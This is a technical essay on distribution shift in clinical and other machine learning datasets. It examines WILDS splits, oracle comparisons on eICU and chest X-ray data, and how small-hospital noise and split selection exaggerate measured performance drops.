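Camelyon17 is the only hospital split in WILDS. The task is to decide whether a small patch of lymph node tissue contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies the data for choosing between versions of the model, and a fifth supplies the test data. Each hospital contributes ten slides.

The published drop of 22.9 points comes from a train-to-train comparison, so it could partly reflect a more difficult test hospital. To check this, Koh and colleagues moved one of the ten test slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0 to 82.9 percent. That slide made up less than 2 percent of the enlarged training set, so the 11.9-point gain is probably much smaller than the full drop caused by the shift. Accuracy was still 10.3 points below the train-to-train figure, and that gap could come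 from the shift or from the test hospital's difficulty. Koh and colleagues also cite earlier work on the same slides, in which varying the stain colours of the training images closed the gap. If that result carries over to this version of the dataset, most of the drop can be recovered and so is not due to difficulty.

The drop also depends on how researchers choose the final model. When Koh and colleagues chose it by its accuracy at the fourth hospital, as in the table, it scored 93.2 percent on the training hospitals and 70.3 percent at the test hospital. When they chose it by its accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals, it scored 98.7 and 65.8 percent. The drop grew from 22.9 to 32.9 points, though the hospitals were the same. Across repeated training runs, accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

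A later run gives similar results. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained the ERM baseline with the same type of network and chose the model by its accuracy on the training hospitals. It scored 96.6 percent at those hospitals, and 78.7 and 67.3 percent at the two held-out ones. This is only one model, but the split still produces a large drop for a network trained from scratch. The result may not hold for large pretrained models.

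### Shifts that WILDS left out

Koh and colleagues also describe several datasets that they examined and rejected. The most instructive contains records of pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, under the stop-and-frisk policy. The task is to predict whether the pedestrian had a weapon. Koh and colleagues oppose the policy and any machine learning version of it, because of overwhelming evidence that it was racially discriminatory. They used the data as a realistic example of large differences between places and groups.

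Koh and colleagues trained a logistic regression on stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested it on stops from 2011 and 2012. Its inputs were things an officer could observe before the stop, such as whether a radio call had prompted it. Officers found a weapon in 3.5 percent of stops. The researchers set the threshold so that the model flagged 60 percent of all pedestrians with weapons, then measured precision, the share of flagged pedestrians who had one. Precision was 0.362 for white pedestrians, 0.183 for Hispanic pedestrians and 0.135 for Black pedestrians. Among the boroughs, it ranged from 0.224 in Manhattan to 0.075 in the Bronx.

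If pooling the data had caused these disparities, a model trained only on the worst-off group should have done better for that group. Koh and colleagues tested this by comparing a model trained on 155,929 stops of Black pedestrians with one trained on the same number of stops from the whole population. Precision for Black pedestrians was 0.131 with the first model and 0.135 with the second. When they repeated the comparison with 69,129 stops in the Bronx, precision there was 0.074 with the Bronx-only model and 0.075 with the other. Because training on a group alone didn't improve precision for that group, they did not try Group DRO, reasoning that giving the group more weight was unlikely to help either.

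Lack of data can't explain the disparities either, because more than 90 percent of the stops were of Black or Hispanic pedestrians. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records are noisier for some groups, perhaps because of biased policing, and that better predictions might require additional variables. Differences in how often a stop found a weapon must also contribute. Black pedestrians stopped on this suspicion were a fifth as likely as white ones to have a weapon, and a lower base rate reduces precision even if the model ranks pedestrians in both groups equally well.

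This experiment does not quite test a held-out site, because the comparison model was trained on all boroughs, and more than a quarter of the available training stops were in the Bronx. It shows that using one model for the whole city did not reduce performance in the Bronx. A model trained only on the other four boroughs might still have done worse there.

In the other rejected datasets, Koh and colleagues found either small drops or drops that they could not interpret:

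- **Driving.** The task was to recognise which of nine kinds of object, such as buses or traffic lights, appear in an image from a car. Accuracy was 87.9 percent in New York, which supplied the training images, and 86.9 in California. A model trained on images from all times of day scored 87.1 percent on a similar mixture and 89.7 on images taken outside daytime. Other researchers have found larger losses on the same data when the task was to locate the objects, so the harm depends on the task as well as the split.
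- **Reviews over time.** Koh and colleagues trained models on Amazon and Yelp reviews from before 2014 and tested them on later ones. Test-to-test comparisons put the largest yearly shift cost at 1.1 points for Amazon and about 3 for Yelp.
- **Product categories.** A model trained on four categories of Amazon reviews scored 75.4 percent on them and more than that on many others. A model trained on clothing reviews did beat it on clothing, by 83.0 to 75.2, but most categories showed modest gaps or none. Some of the category-specific models had much less training data, so these gaps may be too small.
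- **DNA binding.** The task was to predict where two proteins attach to DNA in different types of cell. For one protein, the score (average precision) fell from 68.3 on the training cell types to 45.0 on liver. A model trained on liver reached only 57.6, so 12.6 points of the drop were shift cost and 10.7 were difficulty.

In the DNA data for the second protein, models trained on a single cell type averaged 62.4 on that type, but models trained on several types averaged only 54.1 on the types in their training data. Either the network was too limited to fit several cell types at once or the inputs lacked the necessary information. Koh and colleagues concluded that a more robust training method would probably not help much.

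### Selecting splits by their drop

WILDS included only datasets where the shift substantially reduced ERM's performance. It therefore shows that some natural splits are harmful, but not how common harmful splits are. Counting the rejected datasets as well doesn't give a reliable rate, because there are only a few of them and Koh and colleagues were looking for harmful shifts, with advice from experts who had encountered such shifts in their own work.

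The same applies within some of the datasets. Koh and colleagues chose the Camelyon17 test hospital because its images looked the most distinctive. Accuracy dropped by 22.9 points there but by only 8.3 points, to 84.9 percent, at the fourth hospital, although the accuracy at the fourth hospital is inflated because the model was chosen by its score there. For GlobalWheat, they took the training and test photographs from different continents. These are reasonable ways to make a demanding test, but they don't estimate how much performance a model would lose at a typical new hospital or farm. For iWildCam and PovertyMap, they held out sites at random, so the drops are more typical of the sites in those datasets.

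Selecting splits for their large measured drops also tends to exaggerate the size of the drop. Suppose the true drop is 5 points on every candidate split, measurements scatter around that value, and a benchmark admits only splits with a measured drop above 10. Every split it admits will appear more than twice as harmful as it is. Selecting splits on which ERM did badly should, if anything, favour the alternatives to ERM, yet IRM, CORAL and Group DRO mostly failed to beat it on these splits.

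If the drop comes from a train-to-train comparison, such a rule would also wrongly admit hospital C in the example above, where there is almost nothing to recover, and reject hospital E, where importing a model lowers performance by 7 points. Koh and colleagues guarded against wrongful admission for most of their regional splits by running mixed-to-test comparisons. A wrongly rejected split is harder to notice. In the driving data, for example, accuracy was higher on images taken outside daytime, but a model trained only on such images might have done better still.

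Estimating how often performance drops requires splits that weren't chosen because they showed a drop. The census comparisons by Liu and colleagues come closer to this, because they tested each model on all the other states. Performance fell by more than five points in just under half of the state pairs. But each drop compares a model's performance in one state with its performance in another, and some states may simply be harder to predict.

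## Oracle models as a test of whether a region is out of distribution

Researchers call a model trained on labelled data from the test site an *oracle*, because its training data include outcomes that a developer would not have for an unseen hospital. Zhang and colleagues used two oracles to conclude that the South was probably not out of distribution.

### Two oracles and the data they use

The *target-only oracle* is trained on the test environment alone, and the *pooled oracle* is trained on all environments, including the test environment. Both are ERM models, and both are tested on data from the test environment that was held out from training.

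The target-only oracle provides the test-to-test reference that Koh and colleagues lacked the data for. The pooled oracle resembles their mixed-to-test reference, except that the test site's data are added to the other training data instead of replacing some of them. The pooled oracle is therefore trained on more data than ERM, as well as more relevant data.

It is easy to confuse this advantage with the one that environment-aware methods have:

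| Model | Uses environment labels | Uses labelled data from the test site |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | no |
| Environment-aware method | yes | no |
| Either of these, with test-domain selection | depends on the method | only to choose between trained models |
| Target-only oracle | no | for training |
| Pooled oracle | no | for training |

The training data's environment labels contain no information about which patients in the South died, so comparing an oracle with ERM doesn't show whether those labels would help.

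The third row matters because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use "oracle" differently, to mean choosing between finished models by their accuracy on labelled data from the test environment. The models never train on those data. Choosing this way still raised ERM's average accuracy on their seven datasets to 68.9 percent, from 67.0 percent when they chose on data from the training environments. Zhang and colleagues found that, on their own version of Colored MNIST, environment-aware methods beat ERM only when they chose the models on test data.

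### The result in the South

For the eICU experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a gated recurrent network, which processes a patient's hourly measurements in order. For each training method, they trained ten models, each with a new data split, new starting weights, and randomly drawn values for the learning rate and any settings specific to that method. They kept the model with the best AUROC, then repeated the procedure five times.

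On average, ERM reached an AUROC of 0.879 in the South, the pooled oracle 0.878 and the target-only oracle 0.852. Choosing the ERM models on the hospitals with no recorded region lowered ERM's figure slightly, to 0.871. (One sentence in the paper lists the South as a training region, which would make the comparison circular. This is evidently a slip for the Northeast, which the paper's summary of the data gives as the third training region.)

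The inference from these numbers has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If the South differed from the training regions in a way that harmed ERM, a model trained on southern data would do better there than ERM.
2. Neither oracle did better.
3. So the South does not differ in a way that harmed ERM.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion can be wrong only if a premise is false. The conclusion is narrower than the claim that the South has the same distribution, which is false according to the tests by Singh and colleagues.

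The result is less surprising given why the South was chosen. Its patients stood out mainly by race, with 20.8 percent African American, against 8.3 percent in the Midwest and under 3 percent in the West and Northeast. But the network's inputs included age and sex but not race, and the South was similar to the training regions in age and sex. The mean age was 63.8, compared with 63.4 to 64.0 there, and 54 percent of patients were men, compared with 54 to 56 percent. Pooling the three training regions also evened out their death rates, giving 11.2 percent overall, close to the South's 11.7 percent.

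### Could the oracles have missed a harmful shift?

The first premise fails if an oracle has too little data. Johnson and colleagues trained a logistic regression on half of 46 eICU hospitals, then trained a local model on a growing number of patients from the largest of the other hospitals. The local model's AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.796 after 2,400 patients, while the imported model scored 0.849. As an oracle test, this would suggest that importing a model loses no performance, but Johnson and colleagues expected the local model to keep improving with more patients. A target-only oracle is a fair reference only in what Londschien and colleagues describe as a data-rich regime, where external data add nothing to a hospital's own.

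A shortage of training data is a likely reason the target-only oracle scored only 0.852. The South had 10,827 patients, of whom about 1,270 died, and the oracle could train on only some of them. The three training regions had 18,007 patients and about 2,020 deaths. Zhang and colleagues describe their oracles as an informal upper bound on what any domain generalisation method could achieve, but all seven environment-aware methods beat this one, with scores from 0.856 to 0.876. It would be fairer to compare the oracle with another ERM model trained on a random sample of patients from the other regions, the same size as the southern training set. If that model also scored about 0.852 in the South, the amount of data would explain the whole difference.

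The pooled oracle has plenty of data, but the other sites can outweigh the test site. If the two invented hospitals where the marker's meaning reverses are pooled, with nine patients from A for each one from B, 74 percent of pooled patients with the marker have the outcome. The pooled oracle therefore predicts the outcome whenever the marker is present, just as a model trained at A does, and both are right for only 20 percent of patients at B. The comparison would show no loss in accuracy from the shift, although a model trained at B would be right for 80 percent. The pooled oracle could avoid this only if other inputs distinguished the hospitals.

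The two oracles fail for different reasons, so it helps to have both. A reversal as drastic as the marker's would have given the target-only oracle a clear lead in the South, despite its smaller training set. The pooled oracle would have had a good chance of revealing a milder shift, since southerners made up more than a third of its patients. Both could still have missed a small shift. Over the five repeats, the standard deviation was 0.010 for the pooled oracle and 0.015 for ERM, so the difference between them is uncertain by roughly 0.02 either way.

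The regional comparison by Singh and colleagues supports the same conclusion without the problem of unequal data, because they took 5,000 stays from every region. The change in AUROC between two regions reflects both the shift and any difference in difficulty. But the differences in difficulty cancel when averaged over all ordered pairs of regions, because each region is used for training as often as for testing. The average drop in AUROC therefore equals the average drop caused by the shift. The median change was practically zero and the spread around it was nearly symmetrical, so the average drop caused by the shift was probably close to zero for their logistic regression.

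### Differences that an average AUROC can miss

The second premise, that neither oracle did better, holds only for AUROC averaged over all southern patients. Calibration could still differ. At the hospitals that Johnson and colleagues held out, observed deaths ranged from 44 percent below the model's prediction to 43 percent above it. Local data can correct such errors by shifting and rescaling the predicted risks, so an oracle could be much better calibrated than ERM and still have the same AUROC.

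This can happen in intensive care. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* examined a widely used severity score, APACHE IVa, in 122,919 eICU admissions. The score ranked patients well in all four ethnic groups, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 0.89. But it predicted that 11 to 12 percent of patients would die, and only 8 to 9 percent did.

Calibration seems to hold up better between whole regions. Singh and colleagues measured the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and lower when predicted risks are too extreme, and found a median change between regions of only -0.008. Differences between groups of patients were larger. The researchers compared African American, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken together, with everyone else. When a model was applied to another region, the share of deaths it failed to flag differed between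 the two groups by a median of 4.0 percentage points, and the calibration slope by 0.10.

These gaps don't prove a harmful shift, since a region's own model may have similar ones. Testing for one would require comparing ERM with the oracles separately for each group. About 2,250 of the southern patients in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues were African American. They are the main reason the region looked distinct, but they make up only about a fifth of the patients used to calculate its average score.

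### The same check on chest X-rays

Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on four public collections of chest X-rays. They trained on images from Boston (MIMIC-CXR) and Stanford (CheXpert), validated on a collection from Bethesda, Maryland, and held out PadChest, from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. They chose PadChest because it was the only collection from outside the United States and because earlier work had found that models transferred worst to it. The network, a DenseNet-121 pretrained on everyday photographs, predicted either eight findings at once or pneumonia alone.

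The table gives the average AUROC on the held-out data for each of Zhang and colleagues' models. For ERM and the environment-aware methods, the scores are for models they chose using data from the training environments.

| Model | South: death in hospital | PadChest: eight findings | PadChest: pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-only oracle | 0.852 | 0.894 | 0.841 |
| Pooled oracle | 0.878 | 0.900 | 0.812 |
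| ERM | 0.879 | 0.862 | 0.718 |
| MLDG | 0.876 | 0.803 | 0.600 |
| IGA | 0.873 | 0.794 | 0.639 |
| VREx | 0.873 | 0.846 | 0.719 |
| CORAL | 0.870 | 0.855 | 0.756 |
| IRM | 0.870 | 0.857 | 0.711 |
| RVP | 0.866 | 0.847 | 0.727 |
| Group DRO | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.725 |

VREx and RVP penalise differences in a model's loss between training environments. IGA is designed to find features that relate to the outcome in the same way in every environment. MLDG holds out training environments in turn to simulate generalising to unseen ones.

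Both oracles clearly beat ERM on PadChest. The target-only oracle's lead is especially convincing because it had fewer than 100,000 images, while ERM had 441,000. For pneumonia it led by 0.123, far more than the variation between repeats, although ERM's results were noisy (a standard deviation of 0.053). The oracle comparison, which showed no harmful shift in the South, can therefore detect one elsewhere.

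On pneumonia, the pooled oracle did worse than the target-only oracle despite training on several times as many images. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) offer a likely explanation in *When More is Less*. They used the same four collections and the same type of network, and tested the effect of adding a second hospital's data to a training set from one hospital. They divided the test images into four groups, the diseased and the healthy at each hospital, and recorded the accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second hospital's data lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test included that hospital's patients.

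The cause appears to be a shortcut that pooling creates. Pneumonia is about five times as common in the Boston images as in the Bethesda ones, so a network trained on both can reduce its loss by recognising the hospital. This is easy, since an 8-by-8-pixel square from the centre of an X-ray was enough to tell Boston and Stanford images from Bethesda and Alicante ones with 99.6 percent accuracy. Extra data seldom helped and often did harm for some findings, including pneumonia, but almost always helped for an enlarged heart, which is easier to recognise. The measure differs from AUROC within one hospital, which would not change if all of that hospital's predictions rose or fell uniformly. Still, the result shows that a pooled oracle can perform worse than the test site's data allow.

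### What an oracle's lead can consist of

Training on local data recovers the performance lost to the shift on PadChest, but a domain generalisation method may not be able to recover it without such data. An oracle can learn anything that predicts the recorded outcome at the test site, including relations that hold nowhere else. Zhang and colleagues point this out, and when they planted a misleading feature in the eICU data, the target-only oracle scored 0.963 by relying on it.

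Some of the lead in PadChest may come from the labels. Pooch et al. (2019) note in *Can we trust deep learning models diagnosis?* that PadChest's labels come from Spanish radiology reports, while those of the other three collections come from English ones. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people reviewed only 27 percent of the PadChest reports by hand. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) present evidence in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that the poor transfer between X-ray collections comes from a shift in the labels, not in the images.

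Suppose the Alicante labels count some faint shadows as pneumonia and the American labels do not. A model trained in Alicante would learn this convention and gain AUROC. A method without Alicante labels could not learn it from the Boston or Stanford images, so it would miss that gain however robust its features were. On such a split, the gap between ERM and the oracle overstates how much an environment-aware method could gain.

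Pooch et al. also found a mark in the top left corner of the average PadChest image. If it appears on every image, it can't help the target-only oracle rank PadChest patients. It could help if only some of the hospital's machines leave it and those machines are used for sicker patients.

An oracle comparison also applies only to the split and task used. The South contains 52 hospitals, any of which could differ from the rest of the country in ways that hurt a model's performance. *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) predicted readmission under a shift between institutions in eICU. A model labelled "Oracle" reached an AUROC of 0.693, while the base model reached 0.513, barely above chance. The gap can therefore be large in the same database when the task and the way of dividing the hospitals are different.

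### Stronger penalties in the South

Several environment-aware methods minimise a sum of two terms:

average training loss + λ × penalty

The penalty measures how differently the model behaves across training environments, and λ sets its weight. At λ = 0 the method is ERM. Zhang and colleagues varied λ on the unmodified eICU data, from values so small that the methods were practically ERM to values that strongly enforced invariance. Performance in the South was best when the methods were close to ERM, and strong penalties could lower it significantly.

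This can happen with VREx, which penalises the variance of the loss across the training regions. Even a sensible model would have different losses in different regions, because deaths are more common in some of them. If a model gave every patient their region's death rate as the predicted risk, its average log loss would be 0.41 in the West and 0.31 in the Midwest. When λ is large, the network can reduce its training objective by closing this gap, and one way to close it is to predict less well in the Midwest. The network then loses information that would also have been useful in the South.

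The sweep is only weak evidence that the South was not out of distribution. Koh and colleagues' search also favoured small penalties on FMoW, even though the shift there causes a large drop in performance. It chose the smallest weights available for both CORAL and IRM, as it did on most of their datasets. Weak penalties can perform best because there is no harmful shift, or because the penalty does not address the shift. Only the comparison with the oracles distinguishes these two cases.

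The southern column of the table does not rank the methods by robustness. The scores run from 0.856 to 0.879, a range not much larger than the variation between repeats. The order also differs from the one on pneumonia, where MLDG, the best environment-aware method in the South, was the worst of the seven, and Group DRO, last in the South, scored slightly above ERM. Some reordering is natural between hospital records and images, but the southern order also reflects how much each method loses by guarding against a harmful shift that was absent. That loss matters to a hospital that can't know in advance whether it will need the protection, but it doesn't measure how well the protection would work.

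## Searching 127 hospitals for one that is out of distribution

Averaging over the many hospitals in a region may hide the peculiarities of any one of them. Spathis and Hyland (2022), in *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Multi-center Critical Care Data*, therefore searched the eICU database hospital by hospital for natural environments that were out of distribution. Zhang and colleagues had turned to artificial shifts after their result in the South, and it is unclear whether these resemble the shifts between real hospitals.

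### The leave-one-hospital-out search

Spathis and Hyland kept the task and the type of network that Zhang and colleagues had used, predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a stay. Leaving out hospitals with fewer than 50 patients gave them 29,082 patients in 127 hospitals. They divided each hospital's patients into a training, a validation and a test set. Then, for every hospital in turn, they:

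1. trained a model on the other 126 hospitals;
2. measured its AUROC on test patients from those 126 hospitals (the in-domain score);
3. measured its AUROC on test patients from the hospital left out (the out-of-domain score);
4. subtracted the out-of-domain score from the in-domain score.

They ranked the hospitals by this difference and took the worst 20 percent as candidates. The twelve largest candidates became the test environment, and eight smaller ones became the validation environment, which they used to decide when to stop training. They dropped three hospitals with too few patients for evaluation. Two of those ranked among the three worst, an early sign that small patient numbers were affecting the ranking. The twelve test hospitals average 181 patients each. Five are in the South, four in the Midwest and three in the West.

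The ranking uses a train-to-train drop, so it favours hospitals whose patients are hard to predict, like the invented hospital C. It can miss one like hospital E, where patients are easy to predict and this hides the performance lost to the shift. Spathis and Hyland considered comparing each imported model with a local one at this stage. They left that comparison for the second stage because local models might overfit and they did not want the search to train on data from the candidate hospitals.

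### What the twelve hospitals' own data added

In the second stage, they trained an ERM model on the remaining hospitals, a target-only oracle on the twelve test hospitals and a pooled oracle on both groups. They tested all three on the same patients from the twelve hospitals. The table gives AUROCs, with 95 percent confidence intervals in the first three rows and standard deviations in the last.

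| Comparison | ERM | Pooled oracle | Target-only oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available training data | 0.71 (0.63–0.79) | 0.72 (0.64–0.79) | 0.71 (0.64–0.78) |
| About 1,500 training patients each | 0.68 (0.60–0.76) | 0.69 (0.61–0.77) | 0.67 (0.59–0.74) |
| The same, with a smaller network | 0.73 (0.66–0.80) | 0.72 (0.64–0.79) | 0.70 (0.63–0.78) |
| Repeated runs with new random seeds | 0.62 (± 0.01) | 0.61 (± 0.04) | 0.58 (± 0.05) |

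In the first row, ERM had 17,962 training patients and the target-only oracle had 1,525. For the second row, Spathis and Hyland sampled patients within every hospital to make the three training sets about equal in size without dropping any hospital. The South lacked this size-matched comparison. Even without its larger training set, ERM did as well as the target-only oracle.

The smaller network, with 34,162 parameters instead of 783,538, raised ERM's score by 0.05, so network size mattered more here than access to the test hospitals' data. The averages over random seeds are much lower than the other scores, and Spathis and Hyland don't explain why. A single training run may therefore be a poor guide to how well these models usually perform.

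The pooled oracle adds little to the comparison. The test hospitals supplied only 7.5 percent of its training patients, so its training data were almost the same as ERM's.

In-domain AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.88 throughout the search. If we take 0.86 as typical, ERM's score of 0.71 in the twelve hospitals is a drop of 0.15. The target-only oracle also scored 0.71 there, so we estimate that none of the drop comes from shift and all of it comes from difference in difficulty. With matched training sets, the estimated drop from shift is −0.01. The search found hospitals where models do badly, but training on those hospitals' data didn't help.

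Spathis and Hyland also tried using groups of similar patients as environments instead of hospitals. They divided the patients into ten age groups of almost 3,000 each and held out the two oldest, and the target-only oracle again did worse than the other two models. The result was similar for the youngest patients. They also formed twenty groups by age and sex, with almost 1,500 patients in each. For young women, the target-only oracle scored 0.82 (0.78–0.86), while ERM and the pooled oracle both scored 0.81. This is the only comparison in the paper where the target-only oracle scored highest, and Spathis and Hyland call the difference marginal. Old women showed no sign of being out of distribution.

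### How chance makes small hospitals look different

Few patients die in a small hospital, so its AUROC depends heavily on how the model ranks each of them. If eleven patients died and the model moves one of them from the top of the ranking to the middle, AUROC falls by about 0.045.

Hanley and McNeil (1982) derived an approximate formula for the standard error (SE) of an AUROC:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

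where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Here A is the true AUROC, n₁ the number of patients who died and n₀ the number who survived. Q₁ approximates the chance that the model ranks two random patients who died above one random survivor, and Q₂ the chance that it ranks one random patient who died above two random survivors. Clinical researchers use the formula to plan studies. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, for example, uses it to calculate a standard error of 0.047 for an expected AUROC of 0.75 with 41 cases and 152 controls.

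Now take a hospital with 100 patients, of whom 11 died, and a model whose true AUROC there is 0.86, the same as everywhere else. Then A² = 0.740, Q₁ = 0.754 and Q₂ = 0.795, so

SE² = (0.120 + 0.148 + 4.899) / 979 = 0.0053

and the standard error is 0.07. The model could easily score 0.75 at this hospital even though nothing is wrong.

When a researcher ranks many such hospitals, the worst ones will mostly be there by chance. If the errors are normally distributed, the worst fifth will score on average 1.4 standard errors below the true value. The table shows this effect for hospitals of different sizes, assuming that 11 percent of patients die and that the true AUROC is 0.86 at every hospital.

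| Patients tested per hospital | Deaths | Standard error | Average AUROC of the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 11 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 44 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| 1,200 | 132 | 0.02 | 0.83 |

The first row is the closest to the actual search. The twelve hospitals have about 2,170 patients, and the oracle trained on 1,525 of them, which leaves at most 54 per hospital on average for validation and testing together. So chance alone could have given the worst fifth an average AUROC of about 0.72, and ERM scored 0.71 in the second stage. The close match is partly luck, because the hospitals vary in size, the formula is rough with so few deaths, and an AUROC for all twelve hospitals together is not an average of twelve AUROCs. Still, the search would have produced a list of hospitals with large drops even if no hospital was different.

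The pattern of results also looks like noise. Almost all the candidates had between 100 and 400 patients, and Spathis and Hyland saw no sign of an out-of-distribution environment among the few large hospitals. Small hospitals also made up most of the other end of the ranking, where the model did better than in-domain. At some of the worst hospitals, AUROC was near or below 0.5, which Spathis and Hyland attribute to an unstable metric.

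Their description of the splits suggests that they used the same test patients again in the second stage. If so, the oracles faced the same unlucky cases, such as a patient with mild readings who nevertheless died. No model, wherever it was trained, would rank that patient as high-risk. ERM and the oracles would therefore both score low even if the ranking of hospitals reflected only noise, as happened here. If the test patients were new, scores that had been low by chance should have recovered towards 0.86, so an AUROC of 0.71 would mean that these hospitals really are harder to predict.

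Some of the luck will have been specific to the models used in the search. These were ERM models trained on nearly the same data as the final one, so the selection should, if anything, have put ERM at a disadvantage in the second stage. This makes it slightly more telling that the oracles did not outperform ERM.

Choosing test hospitals by patient demographics would have given a different list. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) identifies three eICU hospitals whose patients differ from the overall sample in age, race or ethnicity. One of them, hospital 283, is among the twelve test hospitals, and the other two are in the training set. Hospital 283 has older patients than most hospitals, and Spathis and Hyland found that AUROC tended to be somewhat lower at hospitals with a higher average patient age.

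### How large a shift the comparison could have missed

The confidence intervals extend about 0.08 either side of each score, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.04. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, that is roughly what a test set with 50 deaths would give. What matters, though, is the uncertainty in the difference between two models. According to the standard formula, which *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* also uses,

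Var(A₁ − A₂) = Var(A₁) + Var(A₂) − 2 Cov(A₁, A₂)

Both models rank the same patients, so an unlucky test set lowers both scores. The interval for the difference would extend about 0.11 either way if the scores were independent, but only 0.05 if their correlation were 0.8. Spathis and Hyland don't report the correlation, so the oracle's true lead could be 0.05 or perhaps more. On the eight findings in PadChest, the target-only oracle led ERM by 0.032. A shift as harmful as that one could have gone unnoticed in the twelve hospitals.

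Spathis and Hyland acknowledge that their small test sets make the findings inconclusive, and they suggest a *paired bootstrap*. It would work like this:

1. Draw a random sample of test patients, with replacement, as large as the test set itself.
2. Calculate both models' AUROCs on that sample and record the difference.
3. Repeat this several hundred times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the differences.

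*A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) makes the same point with a formula that reduces the standard error of the difference by accounting for the correlation. Spathis and Hyland had already drawn 500 bootstrap samples for each score, so a paired version would have needed no further training. However, it would not cover the variation between training runs, which was large for the target-only oracle.

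Pairing has limited benefit with so few deaths. Even with a correlation of 0.8, reducing the margin to 0.03 would take about 155 deaths, or roughly 1,400 test patients. The largest hospital in this cohort has only about 1,200 patients in total.

The other check they suggest is a simulated null distribution, which shows how much the hospitals' scores would vary if the model's expected performance were the same everywhere. One could randomly assign all test patients, along with the model's predictions for them, to imaginary hospitals, each with as many deaths and survivors as a real one. Repeating this a thousand times would show how low the worst fifth falls by chance. If the real worst fifth were lower than almost all the simulated ones, some hospitals would truly differ, though perhaps only in difficulty.

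The experiment could also have missed a shift because Spathis and Hyland merged the twelve hospitals into one test environment, so it could only detect a shift that many of them shared. For example, if a low temperature were a bad sign at six hospitals and a good sign at the other six, an oracle trained on all twelve would learn to ignore temperature, even though a local model could use it at each hospital. Separate oracles would avoid this problem, but each would have had only about 127 training patients, with around 14 deaths, which is far too few.

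### Variation between hospitals in other studies

Other work on eICU reports large differences between hospitals or large gains from domain generalisation, which seems to contradict Spathis and Hyland. Whether it contradicts them depends mostly on the in-distribution reference.

Johnson and colleagues found that their model's AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933 across the held-out hospitals, compared with 0.854 in cross-validation. They kept only hospitals with at least 500 stays and tested on all of them, so their scores are much less noisy than those in the search. For 500 patients with a death rate of 7 percent, the standard error would be about 0.04. The 0.933 could be luck, but 0.688 would be about four standard errors below the cross-validation score. So the model probably ranks patients worse at some hospitals than at others.

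This is a train-to-train comparison, so it can't separate the performance lost to distribution shift from difficulty. Their comparison with a local model does address that loss. The imported model outperformed the local one at the largest held-out hospital, and results at two other hospitals were similar. Rescaling the inputs with each hospital's own means and standard deviations made no noticeable difference, though it should have helped if the hospitals' measurements differed by a constant or a scale factor. These results agree with those of Spathis and Hyland.

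Singh and colleagues measured changes in AUROC from each model's score at its own hospital. With about 163 stays, 11 deaths and an AUROC of 0.80, that score would have a standard error of 0.08, which alone would spread the middle half of the changes over about 0.11. The reported range for the middle half, from −0.065 to 0.032, is slightly narrower, so the spread between pairs of hospitals is not evidence that some pairs transfer worse than others. The noise may also explain why the changes correlated only weakly with the distance between hospitals, measured by MMD.

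The median change of −0.018 is more informative. Differences in difficulty cancel out, as they did for the regions, so the shift between two hospitals probably lowers performance by about 0.02 on average. This doesn't conflict with the search either, because Singh and colleagues trained each model on a single hospital, whereas Spathis and Hyland trained theirs on about a hundred. For example, the model that Singh and colleagues trained at hospital 73 did much worse elsewhere, though the hospital's unusually low death rate may explain some of the drop. But in the study by Johnson and colleagues, the multi-hospital model did better at hospital 73 than the local one.

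*An Iterative Self-Learning Framework for Medical Domain Generalization* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) presents the strongest challenge. It introduced SLDG, a method that clusters patients separately by each type of information, such as diagnoses or medications, and trains a classifier for each cluster without using environment labels. Its best-known result is an improvement of up to 11 percent over the best competing method.

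That figure is a relative gain in AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which for random guessing roughly equals the frequency of the outcome. It comes from predicting readmission in eICU, where SLDG scored 0.186 and the best competitor 0.167. For death in eICU, the gain was 3 percent. On MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston hospital, split here by year, the gains were 10 and 6 percent.

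Wu and colleagues also report a target-only oracle, which lets us measure how much the shift lowers performance. A gain over competing methods doesn't show this. For eICU, they tested on the Midwest and trained "Base", an ordinary model, on the other three regions. The table gives AUROCs.

| Outcome in the Midwest | Base | SLDG | Target-only oracle | Oracle's lead over Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
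| Death | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.839 | 0.036 |
| Readmission within 15 days | 0.510 | 0.623 | 0.677 | 0.167 |

The oracle performed best even though its region supplied fewer admissions than the other three combined (about 36,000 against 60,000). For death, this conflicts with the near-zero average shift cost that Singh and colleagues found between regions. One reason is that Wu and colleagues chose the Midwest because it had the largest gap in a pilot study, which compared models trained inside and outside each region. They therefore selected by shift cost, as Spathis and Hyland had considered doing. Picking the largest of four gaps exaggerates its size, but probably only by about 0.01, because the test set contains around 200 deaths.

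The difference in inputs is another likely reason. Wu and colleagues used recorded diagnoses, treatments, medications and laboratory tests, and what a hospital orders and records depends partly on local habits. Spathis and Hyland mainly used vital signs and a few other measurements. They did find that models tended to do worse at hospitals in the Midwest and at those with no recorded region, and they recommend using these two groups for future regional splits.

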